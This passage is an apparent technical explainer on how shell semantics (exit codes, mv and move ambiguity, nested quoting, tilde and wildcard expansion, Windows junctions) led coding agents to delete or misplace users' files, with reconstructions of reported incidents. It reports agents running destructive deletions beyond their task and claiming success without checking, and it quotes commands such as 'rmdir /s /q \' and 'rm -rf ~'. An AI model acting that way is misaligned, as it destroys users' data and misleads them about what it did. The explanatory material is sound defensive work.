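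The harness can also lose the exact exit code. If it starts PowerShell with `-Command`, PowerShell returns only 0 or 1 unless the command line ends with `exit $LASTEXITCODE`. Without that ending, a complete copy by `robocopy` and a failed one would both reach the model as 1.

### When nobody uses the status

Some harnesses don't receive an exit status for each command. Terminus 2, for example, types the agent's commands into tmux, a program that keeps a terminal session open, and reads the text on the screen. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) lists the exit status of each command among the signals missing from this kind of setup. The shell inside the session stores the last command's status, but the agent has to run `echo $?` to see it.

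The harness described in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) passes on the exact exit code and marks every non-zero code as an error. This works well for a plain `pytest`. But it also marks a `grep` that finds no matches and a `diff` between two different files as errors, so the model still has to know what each program's exit codes mean. The harness can only mark the status that the shell returns, so a failed test run piped into `tail` would still look like a success.

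Programs written to check other programs can make the same mistake. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a release test, found in an audit of an agent harness, that stored a program's exit code but never read it. Instead, the test checked that every item in one section of the program's output was on a list of expected items. When the program crashed, it printed nothing, so there were no unexpected items and the test passed.

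Someone who finds a false "all tests passed" in an agent's transcript can usually locate the fault by running the test program again on its own, followed by `echo $?`. If that prints 0 although tests failed, the program is at fault. If it prints 1 but the agent's original line returned 0, the shell dropped the status. If the original line also returned 1, either the harness didn't pass the status on or the model's report didn't reflect it, and the transcript will show which.

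## Moving and renaming when the destination may not exist

The Unix command `mv`, short for "move", can destroy a user's files when an agent is wrong about whether a folder exists. This can happen even when `mv` does exactly what its manual describes and correctly returns an exit status of zero, which means success.

The effect of `mv april.csv archive` depends on what is already on the disk. If `archive` is a folder, `mv` puts `april.csv` inside it. Otherwise, `mv` renames `april.csv` to `archive`, replacing any existing file with that name.

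### One command for two jobs

The POSIX standard gives `mv` two forms:

`mv source_file target_file`

`mv source_file... target_dir`

The last name in an `mv` command is either the new name of a single file (the first form) or an existing folder that receives one or more files (the second form). The user doesn't say which form applies, so `mv` checks the disk and uses the second if the last name is an existing folder. Hitachi's *mv command (moves files or directories)* describes a version with the same two forms that also runs on Windows.

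Unix uses one command, `mv`, for both moving and renaming because, within one disk, they are the same operation. A folder is a list of names, each pointing to a file's data. Moving and renaming both change entries in these lists and leave the data where it is. Both use the system call `rename` (a system call is a request to the core of the operating system), which takes the old path and the complete new path. If `archive` is a folder, `mv` adds the file's name and requests `archive/april.csv`. Otherwise, it requests `archive`. The system receives the new path after `mv` has chosen it, so it cannot detect that the user meant the other one.

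If a file already has the new name, `rename` replaces it in one step, so no other program ever finds the name missing. Programmers rely on this when, for example, a text editor writes the new version of a document under a temporary name and then renames it over the old one, so that a crash never leaves half a document. But the old file does not go to a recycle bin. Folders are better protected, because a file can't replace a folder and a folder can replace only an empty folder. Since 2014, Linux has had a variant of the call that fails if the new name is already taken, but by default `mv` doesn't use it to prevent replacement.

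Copying has the same ambiguity. The first time an agent runs `cp -r config backup`, `backup` doesn't exist, so `cp` creates it as a copy of `config`. If the agent runs the same line again a week later, `backup` exists, and `cp` puts the new copy in `backup/config`. Anyone who restores from the top level of `backup` then gets the week-old settings.

The copying program `rsync` avoids this because its layout depends on how the source path is written, not on whether the destination exists. `rsync -a config backup` copies the folder itself, so the files end up in `backup/config`. With a slash after the source, `rsync -a config/ backup` copies only the contents. Each command gives the same layout however often it runs, but the two differ by only one character. The slash also doesn't have the same effect in every tool. On Linux, `cp -r` ignores a slash after the source, while on macOS it copies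 the contents, as `rsync` does.

### Three files, one name

Suppose an agent believes it has created a folder called `archive`, but the folder doesn't exist. The agent then moves three spreadsheets to `archive`, one at a time.

| Command | Folder listing afterwards | What `archive` contains |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | `april.csv`, `june.csv`, `may.csv` | Does not exist |
| `mv april.csv archive` | `archive`, `june.csv`, `may.csv` | April's figures |
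| `mv may.csv archive` | `archive`, `june.csv` | May's figures |
| `mv june.csv archive` | `archive` | June's figures |

The first command renames April's spreadsheet to `archive`. The second replaces it with May's, and the third replaces May's with June's. All three print nothing and return zero. If the agent then runs `ls archive`, it prints `archive`, because `ls` lists a single file by its name, and the agent could take this as confirmation that the folder exists. `test -d archive`, which checks for a folder, would return 1.

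An agent can also get this result with a single command line. Both `for f in *.csv; do mv "$f" archive; done` and `find . -name '*.csv' -exec mv {} archive \;` run `mv` once per file.

A single command with a wildcard is much safer. The shell expands `mv *.csv archive` to three spreadsheets and a destination, and only the second POSIX form accepts more than one source. That form requires the destination to be a folder, and `archive` is not one, so `mv` returns 1 and leaves all three files where they are. A programmer demonstrated this on the forum Hacker News, in a discussion mirrored on the site frontpage, and got the message "No such file or directory". Another participant then tried a single file, and `mv` renamed it and returned 0.

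So the protection depends on how many files match. If the folder contains only one spreadsheet and `archive` doesn't exist, `mv *.csv archive` renames the spreadsheet to `archive`. If an agent forgets the destination in a folder with exactly two spreadsheets, `mv *.csv` expands to `mv april.csv may.csv` and replaces May's figures with April's.

Agents have lost files by giving many of them the same name. *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, describes a simple renaming job that ended in "mass accidental deletion via overwrite". The agent wrote a script for bash, but the computer ran it in zsh, the standard shell on macOS. Many of the new names probably came out identical because bash stores the matched parts of a name in a variable that zsh leaves empty by default. The agent didn't check for duplicate names beforehand or count the files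 afterwards, and the user found no local snapshots to restore from.

### The Gemini CLI incident

The best-known case of an agent losing files in a move happened in July 2025, when Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI on a Windows computer and comparing it with Claude Code. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the event to 21 July.

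Gupta asked Gemini to rename a desktop folder of coding experiments to "AI CLI experiments" and move its files to "anuraag_xyz project". WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) recounts that Gemini found it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed to create a new folder and move the files there instead.

Gemini ran `mkdir`, which creates a folder, with a path one level up, so that the new folder would sit beside the old one on the desktop. Then it ran this command:

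`move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

The two dots stand for the folder above the current one. When Gemini found some subfolders still in the old location, it tried to move them individually and treated the whole job as a success.

According to LatestLY, Gupta then searched the desktop for the new folder, used the file manager and checked the path again, but the folder wasn't there. The original folder was empty. He asked Gemini to put the files back, and it tried to move them out of the folder he couldn't find.

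Gemini finally gave up and wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." It added that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that its security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder.

On 25 July Gupta published an analysis that built on the same idea. In this account, `mkdir` failed and Gemini didn't detect the failure. Because the destination didn't exist, the Windows `move` command then renamed each file to "anuraag_xyz project", and each file replaced the one before it, as in the three-spreadsheet example. WinBuzzer and the AI Incident Database repeated this account, and a news report that Slashdot quoted stated that "only the last file survived".

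Gupta was much more cautious than the people who repeated the story. He wrote above the technical part, "I have almost zero knowledge of how the Windows CLI tool actually works". He said AI had helped him analyse and write that part, and he asked experts to correct it.

### Does the explanation hold?

Several experts have tested the explanation, and it has serious problems. The first is that people have tested it against the wrong shell. In early July 2025, Google's documentation gave Gemini CLI's Windows shell as `cmd.exe`. Gemini CLI now uses PowerShell for its commands on Windows, but it switched on 16 October 2025, according to kaluchi (2026), a proposed change to its code. The AI Incident Database links to a record that it calls the "full powershell conversation", but Gupta probably typed his requests in a PowerShell window while Gemini CLI passed its own commands to `cmd.exe`.

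The difference matters because both shells have a command called `move`. In PowerShell, `move` is an alias for `Move-Item`. Microsoft's *Move-Item* explains that if someone moves several files to a missing folder, the command gives the first file the folder's name, then reports an error because that name is taken. The command replaces an existing file only with the option `-Force`. A user in the forum thread *Script to copy and move files* tried moving files to a missing folder and also found that the first file took the folder's name.

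The three-spreadsheet example would therefore do little damage in PowerShell. April's file would get the wrong name, the next two commands would fail with an error, and no figures would be lost.

PowerShell's copy command is less safe than its move command. Microsoft warns that if `Copy-Item` is told to copy a folder's contents to a destination that doesn't exist, it copies all the files into one file. The originals survive, but an agent that then deletes them to complete a "move" would lose nearly everything.

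In `cmd.exe`, `move` renames a single file when the destination doesn't exist. Gupta's analysis cited Microsoft's documentation for the claim that `move` renames a file in this case. Three people in the frontpage thread checked the page and couldn't find the claim there, though its absence doesn't prove much. The remaining question is whether `move` also does this with a wildcard.

Participants in the thread disagreed about this. One wrote that `move` stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another insisted that it creates the missing folder and moves the files into it. They can't both be right in general, but neither participant said that `move` replaces one file after another.

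The manual for JP Software's alternative Windows command shell indirectly supports the first answer. That shell's `MOVE` command also rejects a wildcard move if the destination isn't a folder. The manual does describe the loss that Gupta's analysis proposed, but only for files that reach the command one at a time, in which case "only the last file will exist as the destination file".

Unlike `mv` on Unix, the Windows `move` command expands wildcards itself. Cadzow's *Unpredictable Results with Windows' MOVE Command* describes a script that sorted archives into folders by the year in their names. The script put `20200110A.zip` into the folder for 2014 because Windows had also given that file a hidden short name, `2014ED~1.ZIP`, and `move` matched the wildcard against both names. This quirk can send a file to the wrong folder, but it wouldn't make a whole set of files vanish.

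`move` can also overwrite an existing file. Microsoft states that the command prompts for confirmation first, unless it runs inside a batch script (a file of `cmd.exe` commands). Gemini CLI started `cmd.exe` with the option `/c` and a single command, which Microsoft's description doesn't cover. So it is unclear whether `move` would have prompted for confirmation, or what it would have done without an answer.

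The subfolders are probably the strongest evidence against the standard explanation. One participant pointed out that `move *` takes only files, which would explain why Gemini had to move the folders separately. When `cmd.exe` moves a folder to a name that doesn't exist, the folder takes that name. JP Software notes that it copies this behaviour for compatibility. So even if `mkdir` had failed, the first subfolder should have become "anuraag_xyz project", and the others should have gone inside it.

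PowerShell also renames a folder when the destination doesn't exist. *Why does Move-Item into a new directory implode the first directory?* describes an attempt to move two folders, `bin` and `lib`, and a text file into a missing folder called `app`. PowerShell renamed `bin` to `app` and moved the other two items into it. No data was lost, but the contents of `bin` were now mixed with the other items. If PowerShell had run Gemini's command when the destination didn't exist, one of Gupta's subfolders would probably have become "anuraag_xyz project", and his files would have survived inside it.

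Every version so far predicts that something would be left to find:

| If `move *`… | Gupta should have found |
|---|---|
| refused the wildcard | His files in the original folder |
| created the missing folder | The new folder on the desktop |
| replaced one file after another | One file called "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop |

He reported that the original folder was empty and that there was no new folder on the desktop. The participant who raised the point about subfolders also looked for a leftover file in the recorded output and found none. This suggests that the files went somewhere else, or that something other than `move` removed them. Two people in the thread suspected the harness because the new folder was outside the project folder that Gemini was supposed to stay in, but they had no direct evidence.

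The quotation marks in the command are another possible cause. Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. When Node.js starts a Windows program, it normally puts a backslash before each quotation mark inside an argument. Many programs handle this correctly, but `cmd.exe` treats the backslash as part of the path. If Gemini CLI passed its commands on in this way, the path would have become `\..\anuraag_xyz project\`, and a path that starts with a backslash begins at the top of the drive. `mkdir` and `move` would have worked, and the files would have been in `C:\anuraag_xyz project`, where neither Gupta nor Gemini looked.

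This is a conjecture, but it fits the empty folder, the missing destination and the apparent lack of errors better than the standard explanation does. Running the same commands through the July 2025 version of Gemini CLI on a Windows computer could test it in a few minutes. If it is right, this is a case of commands going to the wrong place, and the files may have been intact when Gemini apologised for destroying them.

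It is also unproven that `mkdir` failed. The main evidence is that the folder wasn't on the desktop, plus a guess by a model that couldn't look outside its own folder. `mkdir` normally prints an error and returns a non-zero status when it fails, so a silent failure would be unusual. There seems to be good evidence that Gemini reported a successful move without confirming that the files had arrived. Gupta's main proposal, that an agent should read the disk after each change, makes sense whatever the mechanism was.

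### Making the destination explicit

One participant in the frontpage thread called the double meaning of `mv` "atrocious design by today's standards" and wanted separate commands for moving and renaming. Separate commands aren't enough, though. Windows has had `ren`, which only renames, since the first version of DOS, but `move`, which came later, also renames.

On Linux, an agent can already specify that the destination is a folder by using the `-t` option, as in `mv -t archive april.csv`. If `archive` isn't an existing folder, `mv` reports an error and moves nothing. This also works inside a loop, so it would have saved all three spreadsheets. But if `archive` already contains an `april.csv`, the new one still replaces it.

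The `-T` option treats the last name as the exact new name, never as a folder to put things in. It is most useful for copying. `cp -rT config backup` puts the contents of `config` directly in `backup` whether or not `backup` already exists, so it never creates `backup/config`. But if `archive` is an existing file, `mv -T april.csv archive` still replaces it.

With `-n`, `mv` never replaces an existing file. In the three-spreadsheet example, April's file would become `archive` and the other two would stay where they were, which is untidy but harmless. However, `mv -n` prints nothing when it skips a file, and some versions of the Linux command still return zero, which signals success. An agent may then report that it moved files that are still in their old place.

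Another participant recommended `--backup`, which renames the old file instead of discarding it. By default this may keep only one earlier version. With three separate moves, moving May's file would rename April's to `archive~`, and moving June's would then rename May's to `archive~`, overwriting April's. `--backup=numbered` keeps every version.

The shortest protection is to end the destination with a slash. On Linux, `mv april.csv archive/` fails if `archive` doesn't exist, because a file's name can't end in a slash. In a test in the thread, a trailing backslash had the same effect in `cmd.exe`, which printed "The system cannot find the path specified" and moved nothing. But the slash doesn't help when the source is a folder, so `mv reports archive/` renames `reports` to `archive`. PowerShell seems to ignore a trailing backslash. In the forum test of `Move-Item`, the user typed the destination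 as `'.\Stuff 3\'`, and the first file still became `Stuff 3`.

An agent can also move the file only if creating the folder succeeds, as in `mkdir archive && mv april.csv archive/`. Since `mkdir` fails when the folder already exists, agents usually add `-p`, which accepts an existing folder but still fails if `archive` is a file, so it would catch a file left by an earlier mistaken move.

This works only if both commands are in the same tool call. Gemini appears to have run `mkdir` and `move` separately, so only the model's reading of the first result connected them. The shell must also support `&&`. `cmd.exe` does, but Windows PowerShell 5.1, which Google's harness now starts by default, rejects the line as a syntax error. In that version, an agent can test for the folder with `Test-Path` and create it if necessary, as an answer to the question about `bin` and `lib` recommends.

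The first command also has to return a nonzero status when it fails. The bug report *Obsidian CLI* describes a note-taking app's command-line program that printed an error but returned zero when a user tried to move a note to a folder that didn't exist. An agent that chained a clean-up step to that move with `&&` would have gone on to delete things even though the move had failed.

The table shows what each form does with `april.csv` on Linux.

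| Command | `archive` doesn't exist | `archive` is a folder with an `april.csv` in it |
|---|---|---|
| `mv april.csv archive` | Renames the file to `archive` | Replaces the old file |
| `mv -t archive april.csv` | Error | Replaces the old file |
| `mv -T april.csv archive` | Renames the file to `archive` | Error |
| `mv -n april.csv archive` | Renames the file to `archive` | Skips the move |
| `mv april.csv archive/` | Error | Replaces the old file |
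| `mkdir -p archive && mv april.csv archive/` | Creates the folder and moves the file | Replaces the old file |

No single option covers both columns, but you can combine them. `mkdir -p archive && mv -n -t archive *.csv` creates the folder if necessary, never renames a spreadsheet to `archive` and never replaces one that is already there. If `archive` already has a file with the same name, the new file stays in the original folder, where a listing will show it. The `mv` on macOS has neither `-t` nor `-T`, but `mkdir -p archive && mv -n *.csv archive/` does the same thing there.

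## When a path names something other than intended

An agent can write the correct path of a real folder and still delete a different one. Three steps between the agent's command and the files on disk can each change what the path refers to. The shell uses quotation marks to decide where the path begins and ends. It also expands symbols such as `~` and `*` into names. Then the operating system follows any links along the path, which may lead to another part of the disk.

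A wrong path usually produces an error or a listing of the wrong folder. The serious losses come from `rm -rf` on Unix and `rmdir /s /q` on Windows, which delete a folder and everything in it without confirmation and bypass the recycle bin.

### Quotation marks between two shells

File names can contain spaces, so `rmdir old files` names two folders and `rmdir "old files"` names one. On Unix, the shell splits the command line before the program starts. On Windows, according to Microsoft's *Why does the runas command require its command line to be quoted?* (2011), each program parses its own command line, so two programs can split the same line differently.

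A quotation mark inside a quoted string needs an extra character to show that it doesn't end the string. Bash uses a backslash for this, and so do the Windows parsing rules that Microsoft (2010) describes. Microsoft chose a backtick for PowerShell, where a backslash is an ordinary character. A model trained on a lot of bash will easily write `\"` in PowerShell too.

This mistake probably cost a Cursor user about 200 GB of files in June 2026. According to the user's report, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the agent had successfully moved a project folder from the desktop to another drive. It then decided to delete the empty folder left behind. With the path shortened, it ran:

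`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\work\old\""`

This line gives `cmd.exe` a single command to run. But Cursor's agent typically works in PowerShell, so PowerShell parses the line first. The published rules of the two shells are enough to reconstruct what probably happened:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| The model writes | `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\work\old\""` |
| PowerShell splits off three arguments | `/c` and `rmdir /s /q \` and `C:\work\old\` |
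| PowerShell starts `cmd.exe` with | `/c "rmdir /s /q \" C:\work\old\` |
| `cmd.exe` runs | `rmdir /s /q \ C:\work\old\` |

In PowerShell, the string ends at the second quotation mark, because the backslash before it has no special meaning. Under Microsoft's published parsing rules, any text directly after a quoted string starts a new argument, so the path becomes a separate argument. The two quotation marks at the end form an empty string and disappear.

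PowerShell then puts quotation marks around `rmdir /s /q \` because it contains spaces, and `cmd.exe` removes them. According to its help text, reproduced in *How cmd.exe extracts a command*, `cmd.exe` strips the first and last quotation marks unless the text between them is the name of a program file.

`rmdir` now has two folders to delete. The first is a bare backslash, which means the root of the current drive, as Microsoft notes in its reference for the command. The `/s` option also deletes everything below the root, and `/q` turns off the confirmation.

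You can see the effect safely by replacing `rmdir` with `echo`. In Windows PowerShell 5.1, `cmd /c "echo \"C:\work\old\""` prints `\ C:\work\old\`, with the stray backslash in front.

The Cursor user thought the command had turned into `rmdir /s /q C:\`, but the recorded output better fits a command whose target was a bare backslash. It contains about 95 KB of "access denied" messages for paths such as `\PROGRA~1\CMAKE_~1`, and none of the quoted paths begins with a drive letter. The account of the damage comes only from this user, who had to reinstall Windows. Cursor's staff replied that the description matched behaviour they already knew about.

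### The same command in other reports

In July 2026 another Cursor user lost most of a D: drive to a command of the same form. The report, *Agent Shell*, counts about 210,000 deletions in roughly 40 seconds. The agent had meant to remove one temporary folder. It received exit code 32 and a note that the folder still existed, and concluded that the cleanup had failed. With `/q`, `rmdir` prints nothing for the files it deletes, so the output contained only errors, but those errors named folders far outside the target, such as `\Program Files`.

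The user attributes the loss partly to the shell working inside the folder it was deleting. In the reconstruction above, the shell's location contributed only by determining which drive the backslash referred to. That location would also explain why the temporary folder survived, since Windows doesn't delete a folder that a running shell is using.

The problem also affects products other than Cursor. In February 2026, a Reddit user reported that a PowerShell script written by OpenAI's Codex had erased the contents of an F: drive. The script was supposed to remove Python's temporary `pycache` folders. Gizmochina's *single character in ai generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) describes how the path shrank to a single backslash, and Herter's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* (2026) traces this to a missing backtick. Both articles rely on the same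 Reddit post.

In July 2026, a user of Google's agent Antigravity reported losing a C: drive, in a forum thread titled *CRITICAL BUG*. In its apology, the agent gave the faulty command as `rmdir /s /q \`. This is again one user's report, and an agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, but the command is the one the reconstruction predicts.

Another Codex report, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, fits the rules above less closely. The agent tried to delete a test folder called `qa,comma` using the same nested quotation marks, and almost everything in the workspace disappeared. The user suspects that the target became the current folder. Under those rules, the target would have been the root of the drive, and a deletion that started there could also have reached the workspace before the command timed out after 14 seconds. But the report doesn't mention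 losses elsewhere on the drive, so the user may be right.

Agents seem to turn to `cmd.exe` when a first attempt at deletion fails or looks incomplete. In *Agent wiped D*, the agent couldn't delete some files because a program was still using them, so it tried `rmdir` through `cmd.exe`. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, the user asked only for a copy of a Git repository. The agent suspected an old build folder hadn't been fully cleared, so it ran PowerShell's `Remove-Item` and then the nested `rmdir`.

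In that thread, Cursor's staff stressed that the user had let the agent run commands without asking for approval. The user replied that nobody would expect copying a repository to be dangerous. Requiring approval might not have helped much, because the command on the screen names the right folder. In a similar thread, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a staff member agreed that reviewing the command beforehand "doesn't catch this case well".

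Checking afterwards can also miss the damage. The June command ended with a short Python test of whether the desktop folder still existed. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user who lost neighbouring projects posted a command that would print `deleted` if the target was gone. Both tests give the same result whether the agent removed only the target folder or the whole drive.

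The simplest fix is to stay in one shell. In PowerShell, `Remove-Item -LiteralPath 'C:\work\old' -Recurse` deletes the folder without passing its path to another program. The documentation for Azure CLI, Microsoft's command-line tool for its cloud service, shows how passing text to another program can change it. PowerShell's own `Write-Host` prints `"some quoted text"` with its quotation marks, but the marks disappear when PowerShell passes the same text to Python.

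### Symbols that the shell expands

A path can also change within a single shell. In bash and zsh, `~` at the start of a word stands for the user's home folder, which holds their documents, settings and passwords. Quotation marks turn this off. For a user called Ana on Linux, `echo ~ "~" ./~` prints:

`/home/ana ~ ./~`

Only the first of the three expands. The other two refer to a file or folder whose name really is `~`.

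A folder literally named `~` is easy to create by accident. `mkdir -p "~/cache"` makes one in the current folder, because the quotation marks stop the shell from expanding `~` to the home folder. Many programming languages don't expand `~` at all, so a script that writes to `~/cache` can do the same.

Docker, which sells isolated environments for agents, describes a bug report from November 2025 in which Claude Code had created a folder named `~` by mistake. The agent later tried to delete it with an unquoted `rm -rf ~`. The shell replaced `~` with the path of the home folder before `rm` started, so `rm` deleted the user's files. `rm -r ./~` would have removed the stray folder.

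On Linux, recent versions of `ls` print a folder named `~` as `'~'` when the output goes to a terminal, and the quotation marks give a person a small warning. When a harness captures the output through a pipe, `ls` prints a bare `~`, and an agent that copies that name into an `rm` command targets the home folder instead.

In a better-known case from December 2025, a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository, and the agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, where `~/` stands for the user's home folder. According to Docker, the user lost the whole home folder of a Mac, including the password store that Claude Code needed to log in. Willison (2025), a programmer who collects notes on AI tools, quotes Claude's later diagnosis that the agent had "accidentally included" `~/`.

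Docker blames the trailing slash, but `~` alone expands to the same folder. Docker also offers several unverified guesses about why the agent added `~/`. The repository may instead have contained a folder named `~`, as in the November case. That would fit the four names, which look like a directory listing with a slash after each folder. Both accounts depend on a single user's report, and Docker has a product to sell.

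Wildcards are just as sensitive to small changes. In a folder that contains `build`, `build.log` and `src`, `echo build*` prints the first two names. With a space before the asterisk, `echo build *` prints `build` and then all three names, so `rm -r build *` would delete all three.

Square brackets are wildcards too. Some web projects have folders with names like `[locale]`, which bash treats as a pattern matching any one-letter name from the letters inside the brackets. `echo [locale]` prints `[locale]` in most folders, but if the folder contains a file called `a`, it prints `a` instead. In *Critical incident*, a Cursor user lost a Documents folder after an agent ran a chain of commands on paths containing `[locale]` and `(auth)`. Cursor's staff pointed to these symbols because `cmd.exe` and PowerShell handle them inconsistently, but didn't establish that the symbols caused this loss.

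### An empty variable

People made this kind of mistake long before agents did. In January 2015 a Linux user reported that Steam, the game store run by Valve, had deleted all the files he owned, including those on an external backup drive. He had moved Steam's folder to another place and left a link behind. Steam's start-up script, which people at Valve had written, tried to find its own folder with this line:

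`STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"`

The line enters the folder that contains the script and stores its full path in the variable `STEAMROOT`. If `cd` fails, `&&` skips the `echo`, and the variable ends up empty. Further down, below a comment that read "Scary!", the script contained:

`rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`

With an empty variable, the command becomes `rm -rf "/"*`, which matches everything at the top of the file system. `rm` couldn't delete the system's files without administrator rights, but it did delete the user's.

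You can reproduce the expansion harmlessly. `dir=""; echo "$dir/"*` prints `/bin /boot /dev /etc` and so on.

Linux's `rm` has a safeguard against deleting `/`, but it doesn't apply here because the shell has already replaced the pattern with a list of separate folders. `set -u` wouldn't have helped either, since the variable was defined but empty. Writing `"${STEAMROOT:?}/"*` would have worked, because it makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is undefined or empty.

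An agent may have made a related mistake in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision", which presumably means two parts of a script used the same variable name for different paths. If so, the variable would have held a valid path to the wrong folder, and a test for an empty value wouldn't have caught the mistake.

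Docker also describes an October 2025 report by developer Mike Wolak that Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the root of a Linux system under Windows. The log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for folders such as `/bin` and `/etc`, similar to what Steam's script would have produced. Since `rm` normally won't delete a plain `/`, the command probably contained a wildcard, perhaps after an empty variable. Wolak had not turned off Claude Code's permission checks.

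### Links that lead to another folder

Even a path that reaches the program unchanged may lead somewhere unexpected. A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that redirects to another path. Suppose a folder called `mirror` contains a link `src` that leads to a project elsewhere on the disk. On Linux or macOS, `find mirror` lists just two names:

`mirror`

`mirror/src`

With `-L`, `find` follows links, so the list also includes every file in the project, under names such as `mirror/src/app.py`. The files appear to be inside `mirror`, but they are the originals.

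`rm -r mirror` removes the link `src` without following it, so the project is left alone. But `rm -r mirror/src/*` deletes files in the project, because the shell follows the link when it expands the asterisk and passes the paths of the real files to `rm`.

Windows has symbolic links as well, but programs often use an older kind of link called a junction, which works only for folders and needs no special permission to create. To most programs, a junction looks like an ordinary folder. Deletion tools treat it differently:

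| Command | Effect if `mirror\src` is a junction to the project |
|---|---|
| `rmdir mirror\src` | Removes the junction only |
| `rmdir /s mirror` | On current versions of Windows, removes the junction along with `mirror` but leaves the project |
| `del mirror\src` | Asks for confirmation, then deletes the files directly inside the project folder |
| Python's `shutil.rmtree("mirror")`, before version 3.8 | Deletes the project's files |
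| The same function since version 3.8 | Leaves the project |

A custom deletion script has to handle junctions too. Python's usual test for a symbolic link, `os.path.islink`, returns false for a junction, so a script that relies on it to skip links will treat the junction as a normal folder and enter it.

### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

A deletion script that Claude Code wrote caused one of the largest losses a user has attributed to it. A developer described the loss in a September 2026 Reddit post, which has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data. It had finished most of its tasks successfully when it came to rebuild a test environment.

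*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, gives the fullest account. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that would first delete the old copy.

The old copy contained 614 junctions, and at least some of them led back into the working project. According to the developer's analysis, the new script followed the junctions and erased the files in the folders they pointed to, instead of deleting only the junctions.

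The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and were meant to be deleted. The developer identified the other 48,218 as working files. The script deleted more than 500 files a second, too fast for anyone to step in, and it had finished before the agent told the developer to stop and read because the agent had broken something.

The deletion also reached the `.git` folder, where Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, stores the contents of each saved version as files. Many of those files were gone, so the developer couldn't recover the project's history from the same disk, and there was no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

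Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. Several news sites covered it, but they all depend on the one developer's post.

Commenters on Reddit mostly blamed the user. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, sums up the mood as "a classic case of FAFO", internet slang for taking a foolish risk and getting the result you deserve. Critics pointed out that a developer who regularly sends code to a remote server can restore it after any accident.

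In *When an AI agent gets filesystem access*, the anonymous commentator claudenews (2026) accepts the point about backups but thinks the tool shares the blame. Many developers wouldn't think of junctions unless one had caused them problems before. The commentator argues that an agent should refuse to touch a folder that leads outside the expected workspace unless the user has explicitly allowed it.

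The two sides are mostly answering different questions, one about the size of the loss and the other about its cause. A remote copy would have made the loss much smaller, and keeping one was the developer's job. But its absence didn't cause the deletion. The developer had asked for an updated mirror, and the agent chose to write its own deletion script even though the tools in the table included safe ones.

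The proposed workspace rule would not have helped if the mirror and the working project were both inside the agent's workspace, because the junctions would never have led outside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which limits the files that commands can reach, might not have helped either. Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. Even where the sandbox works, an agent usually needs permission to change the project it is working on. A script that stops at every junction would have avoided the problem wherever the files were.

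### A correct path to the wrong folder

Some deletions look like path errors but aren't. In August 2026 a Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup and lost a whole Windows profile, the folder that holds a user's documents and settings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent thought it had put the backup in the wrong place and ran this command to remove it:

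`rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`

The agent was apparently using a Unix-style shell on Windows. Such shells commonly write `C:\Users` as `/c/Users`. `rm` deleted the folder that the agent had named. There was no second shell to misread the quotation marks, the path contained no symbols to expand, and the report doesn't mention a link.

The immediate cause was a mistake about what the folder contained, and the two ways of writing the path probably contributed to it. Tom's Hardware suggests that the agent expected `C:\Users` and took the Unix spelling for a stray copy. Such copies can appear when a script passes `/c/Users/harih/backup` to an ordinary Windows program, which may create a folder called `c` at the top of the drive and put the backup inside it. An agent that knew this could reasonably suspect a misplaced backup, but it should have checked before deleting anything.

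This account also comes from a single post, and the user says the agent wiped the "entire drive", which is more than the command would delete. Listing the folder first would probably have prevented the loss, because the agent would have found the user's own documents there instead of a fresh backup. Quoting or expanding the path differently would not have helped.

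## Commands that ask a question when nobody is there to answer

Some commands stop partway and wait for a reply. One example is `docker system prune`, which deletes unused data from Docker, a tool for running programs in isolated containers. Docker's manual shows that the command first lists what it will remove, then prints "Are you sure you want to continue? [y/N]". The capital N marks the default, so the command removes nothing unless the user agrees.

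Some commands request confirmation to protect users from mistakes that are hard to undo. Others stop because they need input. `ssh-keygen`, which creates a login key, prompts for a passphrase to protect it, and `git commit` opens a text editor if the user hasn't supplied a message. In each case the program tries to read from the keyboard, and the operating system suspends it until input arrives. When a harness has started the program, what happens next depends on how the harness connected the program's input.

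### Closed, open, or attached to a terminal

If the harness closes the input, the program reaches the end of it at once, as `tar -w` does in the backup example, and either stops with an error or falls back on a default. If the harness leaves the input open as a pipe that nobody writes to, the program waits. The program also waits if the harness attaches a pseudo-terminal, a software imitation of a keyboard and screen. It may then ask questions it would otherwise skip, because many programs check for a terminal before asking anything.

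Under the POSIX rules published by The Open Group, the command `rm` asks before deleting a file if the user gave the `-i` option, or if the file is write-protected and the input is a terminal. The `-f` option turns off the question in both cases.

| Command on a write-protected file | At a terminal | With input closed |
|---|---|---|
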